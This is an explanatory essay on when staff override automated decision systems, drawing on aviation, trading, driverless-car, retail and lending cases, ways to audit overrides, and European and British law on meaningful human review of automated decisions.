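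The BFU thought the crew would have followed the TCAS advisory if the controller hadn't already told them to descend, and it didn't blame their decision on a general dislike of the system. Like the participants in the soldier experiment who gave their own answers first, they received the machine's advice after they had committed themselves. Their manuals were also inconsistent. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as a help when pilots had no contact with controllers. The crew had done TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because the available simulators lacked the equipment. The copilot who twice drew attention to the advisory had no official role on the flight.

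Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, argues that American pilots were unfair to blame the Russian crew, because US rules gave TCAS priority over controllers, while International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules did not specify which took priority. The BFU described the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory.

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller told them before, during or after it, unless doing so was too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. The exception allows for conditions that pilots can detect and TCAS may not, such as a problem with their own aircraft, but it doesn't let pilots act on a guess about the other aircraft, whose crew will be following the matching advisory.

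The BFU also wanted controllers to receive the advisories automatically, so that they wouldn't depend on a pilot finding a gap on the radio. An audible alarm had sounded at the Zurich controller's workstation 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it, so the BFU asked for an alarm that would continue until the controller acknowledged it. That should help when nobody hears a warning, but people can acknowledge warnings without considering each one, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of them in one click.

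A rule doesn't guarantee that pilots will follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to Squawk7777's (2013) summary of the Swiss investigators' report, posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed its automated advisory at first, then switched to the controller's instructions.

### Why successful overrides seldom reach investigators

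In all three cases a person's decision made things worse. This doesn't mean that people usually make things worse, because investigators choose cases by their outcome. If the assistant in Michigan had answered "Yes", the Waymo car would have waited for the bus to leave, and the NTSB would not have investigated.

The Citigroup trader's cancellation is the clearest example in these cases of a person stepping in to limit harm. It stopped an algorithm that still had more than $23 billion of shares available to sell. But the trader was correcting their own mistake rather than the algorithm's, and the cancellation appears in the regulators' notices only because the sale had already moved the market. If the trader had clicked "Cancel all" at 08:56, there would have been little record of the $444 billion error beyond a cancelled order.

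To judge whether overriding makes accidents more likely, investigators need to know how often staff override the machine in similar situations, as well as how many accidents involved an override. Suppose investigators examine 20 accidents and find an override in 15. If staff override the machine in 15 out of every 20 similar situations, overriding makes no difference to the risk. If they do so in only one situation in 20, overriding makes an accident 57 times as likely, and if they do so in 19 out of 20, it cuts the risk by more than 80 per cent.

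The argument over Waymo has the same gap. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January 2026, and that Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass one. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to estimate a rate. Judging the remote assistants would also require knowing how many questions they answered correctly, and Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey's office even how often they intervene.

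Aviation partly avoids this problem by investigating close calls as well as crashes. The Swiss investigators' *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680* covers a conflict near Bern between two airliners in which one crew reported climbing on a TCAS advisory and the other reported descending. Reports like this let researchers compare crews who followed their advisories with crews who didn't. But they leave out conflicts that a controller or pilot resolved before an alarm sounded.

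Reviews done before anything goes wrong avoid choosing cases by outcome, but they can be too generous. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls on the business that included the London desk. They judged four badly designed but all 19 to be operating effectively, and rated the controls 79 per cent effective overall. Investigators who arrive after a loss can be too harsh, because they know which warning mattered and may find it hard to imagine missing it.

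A random sample of overrides, like the one that would tell the two warehouses apart, is chosen regardless of how the overrides turned out. Citigroup could take 100 occasions when traders clicked "Cancel all" and 100 when they clicked "Override soft warnings", and check what each order contained. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record drivers who fail to stop. If the cameras also kept footage of cars that did stop, the school district could count how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each waited for children to board.

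## Telling a faulty system from misplaced distrust

In the trials, operating logs and lending records alike, staff most often improved on software when they knew something about a particular customer, product or place that the software had no record of. The car parts buyers, the trade creditors and the planners who made large changes to forecasts all seem to fit this pattern. Small, habitual changes did worse.

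The laboratory experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since many participants rejected models that had just outperformed them. But those participants had no information that the model lacked, so their overrides could seldom help. The trade creditors thought well of their model, so distrust probably affected them much less than it did the laboratory participants.

The trials' results also conflict. The car parts retailer lost profit by following its buyers' vetoes, while Zalando's second trial found no clear gain from blocking its managers' changes. The buyers could only keep products that the software recommended removing, so caution and habit could only lead them to keep more. Zalando's managers could exceed a weekly limit that stopped the algorithm from acting on the company's own forecasts, which made it easy for them to improve on its decisions. These differences may explain the conflict,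 but two firms are too few to confirm it.

Investigators usually open a case after something has gone wrong, so incident investigations make overrides look worst. Interviews probably make overrides look better than they are, because staff describe the ones they can defend. Neither source shows how often staff are right to override, but both suggest possible causes that an employer can test.

### Six patterns of overrides

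An employer can learn more from where and when overrides occur than from how many there are. Each pattern below has at least two plausible causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered in one situation, across all staff | The software lacks a fact or ignores a cost | A shared habit | Carry out the software's decision in a random share of those situations |
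| Clustered in a few people | Distrust or overconfidence | They handle harder cases or know more | Give everyone the same past cases, with known results |
| Rising after a visible error | Staff have lost more confidence than the error justifies | The software has got worse, or staff have learned where it fails | Audit random decisions from before and after, and see where the new overrides fall |
| Following pay or workload | Incentives or effort | Busy periods also bring harder cases | Change the pay or the effort for a random half of staff |
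| Improving results | Staff have private information | The software is so crude that many changes would help | Improve the software, then measure the overrides again |
| Close to zero | The software is good and staff know it | Staff don't check, or hide their objections | Plant known errors, and compare the records with what happened |

Alibaba's packers fit the first row, because they kept moving the same kinds of package to larger boxes. Couriers in Shanghai also shared a preference, for the nearest stop, but the researchers found no sign that it saved time. A firm that changed its software to suit both groups would have fixed a fault in the packing software but copied a bad habit from the couriers.

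For the second row, suppose two of a bank's ten loan officers make 60 per cent of its overrides. They may distrust the score, or they may handle the small businesses for which it works worst. If all ten judge the same 50 old applications and those two still depart from the score most, the difference comes from the officers rather than their usual cases. The repayment records then show whether they were right. Each officer needs enough cases, because a rate based on a few decisions varies a lot by chance.

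A rise in overrides after an error resembles the behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*, where people became less willing to bet on a model after seeing it make mistakes. Looking at which decisions staff now override helps to separate overreaction from learning. If a sales forecast fails badly at Easter and a planner starts changing it every week, she has probably lost confidence in it generally, but if she changes it only before public holidays, she has learned something specific about when it fails.

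Staff at the Canadian lender gave discounts that fitted how the lender paid them, so their case belongs in the fourth row. The US car dealers show why the fifth row needs caution. Their overrides raised their lender's profit but, by the researchers' calculation, would have added very little if the price list had been better. Good results from overrides can therefore reflect poor software as well as well-informed staff.

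The last row is the hardest to interpret. Some Amazon warehouses edited hours by hand, so their records could make it look as if managers agreed with the staffing software when they were working around it.

### When overrides are scarce

Workload can also affect the timing of overrides. In St Louis, caseworkers decide whether homeless households go to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that caseworkers' overrides shifted towards whichever service had places open up recently, and that override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year.

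The researchers model scarcity by limiting how many overrides a caseworker can make in a given period. She should use one only if the benefit exceeds the value of saving it for later. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. Half of all decisions offer no benefit from an override, and the other half offer 10 points on average, so saving the override is worth 5 points. If she could gain 4 points by overriding the first decision, she should let the software's decision stand even though she knows a better one, and her log will show that she accepted it.

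Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying every potential benefit by the same amount doesn't change how often the caseworker overrides, because the value of saving an override changes by the same proportion. Two offices could therefore have the same override rate while one did twice as much good with its overrides. The caseworker's best strategy depends on how the benefits vary. She should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, and use her overrides early if the gains are all similar.

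That could explain the peak early in the fiscal year, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and the timing of new arrivals could also produce it. They also had to infer the rule caseworkers were departing from by fitting decision trees to past assignments, so some apparent overrides may be errors in the inferred rule. Still, an employer that introduced software at the start of a year and saw overrides fall should check whether staff had come to trust it or had used up their allowance.

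### Logs, audits and planted errors

Most of the checks need a log that records the machine's decision beside the person's, for accepted decisions as well as overrides. Reviewers can't tell from NESO's skip rate or Amazon's published delivery routes which choices were overrides, because neither includes the machine's decision. The log should also include the software's version and the data it had at the time. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the routing software already had data on a road closure when the driver avoided the road.

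The random audit suggested for the two warehouses with identical override rates works best if the auditor doesn't know which decisions came from the machine. The sample also needs to include more accepted decisions than overrides, because mistakes are usually rarer among accepted decisions. If 2 per cent of accepted decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 of them has a 13 per cent chance of finding no errors. If she checks 300, she should find about six.

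An audit shows how many errors staff missed, but real errors may be too rare to show how well a particular person spots them, so the employer can plant some. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to the screens of staff who check luggage. If a supervisor lets all 20 planted errors through, she probably notices fewer than one in seven errors of that kind. If she catches 18 and has overridden nothing else all month, her low override rate is much more likely to reflect justified trust.

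The system must cancel each planted error as soon as the person has responded, so that it never takes effect. Planted errors also raise the error rate that staff see. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and the employer plants an error in every 50, staff will see errors about 21 times as often as they otherwise would. They may become more alert than usual, so that the test overstates how well they normally catch errors, or they may lose confidence in the software, as the forecasting experiments suggest. Telling staff immediately which errors were fake should limit the loss of confidence.

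### Enforcing a few recommendations at random

None of these methods shows what an overridden recommendation would have achieved. Amazon argued that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. But a firm already sees the results of the recommendations its managers accept, and it can learn about the rest by enforcing a small random share of those they try to override.

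If Amazon enforced every automated decision, it would find out whether eight people could run an area, but not whether the manager's ten would have done better. Managers who couldn't act on their own judgement would also have little reason to record it.

Suppose managers at one site override 400 recommendations a month, and their choices cost an average of £10 more per decision than the software's, with a standard deviation of £50. If the firm enforces one in ten of the overridden recommendations and lets the managers' choices stand in the rest, it needs about 220 enforced cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One site would collect them in five and a half months, and six similar sites would together take less than a month.

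In a warehouse, moving one employee affects the neighbouring areas, so the firm might have to randomise whole shifts instead of single decisions. The trial would then take longer but would still be much smaller than general enforcement.

The method suits decisions where mistakes do small, reversible harm, such as prices and box sizes. Nobody should use it to send a car past a school bus or to make a pilot ignore a warning. In those cases, a firm can replay recordings or use a simulator instead. Even in a warehouse, managers need an emergency veto, and the analysis should keep the vetoed cases in the enforced group. Dropping them would remove many of the software's worst recommendations and make it look better than it is.

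Excluding dangerous cases also has a drawback, because staff may know most about those cases. A bank that leaves out every applicant its officers suspect of fraud will learn whether their ordinary refusals are sound, but not how well they spot fraud.

### Retraining on overrides

If a firm skipped the checks and retrained its software on what staff did instead, the software would learn mostly from corrections at the first of the two warehouses with identical override rates, but from nine mistakes for every correction at the second.

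Training the software on overrides might lower the override rate at both sites, because the software would come to agree with the staff. At the second site, staff would accept the system more often even though it had got worse. Training on outcomes avoids this problem, especially if the data include some recommendations that were enforced at random. Where outcomes are unavailable, the firm could train only on overrides that an auditor has confirmed.

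### When to call in a human

Software can also refer some questions to a person and answer the rest itself, as driverless cars do with remote assistance. Referring the questions on which people and software disagree most can waste people's time, as Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Should Humans Step In?*.

Suppose software rates loan applicants out of ten for job security, and its ratings are always two points higher than an officer's. The gap is large, but the bank can subtract two points without asking her. The software also rates every business plan at about five, while the officer's ratings range from two to eight and average five. The average gap is zero, but her ratings distinguish between applicants whom the software rates about the same. Her ratings are worth paying for if they help predict repayment.

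Under a linear model, Tan and colleagues reduce the value of asking about one factor to a product:

value of asking = (predictive strength)² × (variation the software can't explain)

If officers' ratings of one factor have an unexplained variation of 4 and a predictive strength of 0.1, asking about it is worth 0.04. If their ratings of another factor have an unexplained variation of 1 and a predictive strength of 0.5, asking about it is worth 0.25, so the bank should ask about the second factor.

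The researchers tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models rated ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and rigour of evidence, and the researchers tried to predict human reviewers' average score. With human ratings of only three aspects, chosen by the rule, the average error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. Choosing the aspects on which people and the model disagreed most worked substantially worse.

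For the test, a language model extracted ratings of the ten aspects from existing reviews, and no reviewer rated each aspect separately. The researchers expect real use to be less accurate. They also treat the human ratings as correct. In a workplace, that assumption would rule out misplaced distrust from the start, so an employer should first check whether staff judge a factor well.

Distinguishing constant overrides from unpredictable ones helps a firm decide how to respond. If a shop manager adds ten loaves to every order, the firm can remove the gap by correcting the cost the software assigns to a missed sale. If her changes vary from day to day in ways the software can't predict, and improve results, the firm should ask for her opinion more often.

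### European rules on the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stay aware of automation bias. The Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring and several uses in employment, but not a shop's forecast of bread sales.

The EU has delayed these duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the requirements whose dates the original proposal would move. Under the final version, rules for the systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

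Staff can have the power to override without using it, and Article 14 gives no figure for how often they should. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to addressing whether they use it, because it restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The GDPR already applies, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves it in force alongside the AI Act.

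In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this law. Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which also worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

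Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Uber also denies ever automating permanent removals, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*.

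### British rules on meaningful involvement

Britain relaxed its version of these rules on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The regulator describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, Inside Privacy, 2026). Firms may now automate more of their significant decisions, but must let people challenge those decisions and obtain human intervention. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

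The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets that phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

- review the decision before the firm applies it;
- have the authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits;
- consider the data behind the decision.

These conditions apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot-checks don't meet them, because the firm applies the other decisions unchecked. The firm should also record how the person was involved. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in its November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

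This limits some of the methods for testing overrides. A bank can use a random audit to measure how good its decisions are, but the audit doesn't turn the unaudited ones into human decisions. If the bank randomly enforced its model's refusals over its officers' objections, those refusals would probably count as solely automated, since nobody could have changed them. The bank would then owe applicants the legal safeguards in Britain and need one of the GDPR's exceptions in the EU. Randomly enforcing approvals should be less contentious, and neither problem arises for decisions about boxes or loaves.

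### A reviewer who never disagrees

American bank supervisors traditionally worried about staff who overrode automated decisions too often, whereas data protection regulators worry about reviewers who never override them. The ICO wrote in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the Dutch authority's guidelines say that human intervention should not be merely symbolic, and group the questions an organisation should ask under people, technology, design, process and governance.

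The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training tells her to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has "rubber-stamped" the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions, although she made the final click. She may still be genuinely reviewing the green candidates. Her overall rate of disagreement would hide this difference, because she might often overrule the tool on green candidates and never on red ones.

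Many employers in the ICO's inquiry believed they were using the scores only to support human decisions, but they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

Uber had a similar difficulty in an earlier Dutch case about drivers it had removed for alleged fraud. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków investigated each case. In April 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than "purely symbolic", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to remove him. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also reports that the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop".

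Neither the ICO's criteria nor the court's reasoning requires a reviewer to disagree with the software. A reviewer who studies each case, could change the result and agrees every time would seem to meet the ICO's test, but this is hard to prove. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who handles 500 has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing an error, so her perfect agreement means little. If it is wrong once in 20, she should have seen about 25 errors, and perfect agreement means she missed them or let them pass.

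The time a manager spends on each decision is also evidence. If she rejects 300 red candidates in ten minutes, she has spent an average of two seconds on each. Her employer could plant some strong candidates among the reds to see whether she notices any, provided it didn't penalise her for the extra time. Setting a minimum number of disagreements would be a poor substitute, because she could meet it by approving red candidates at random.
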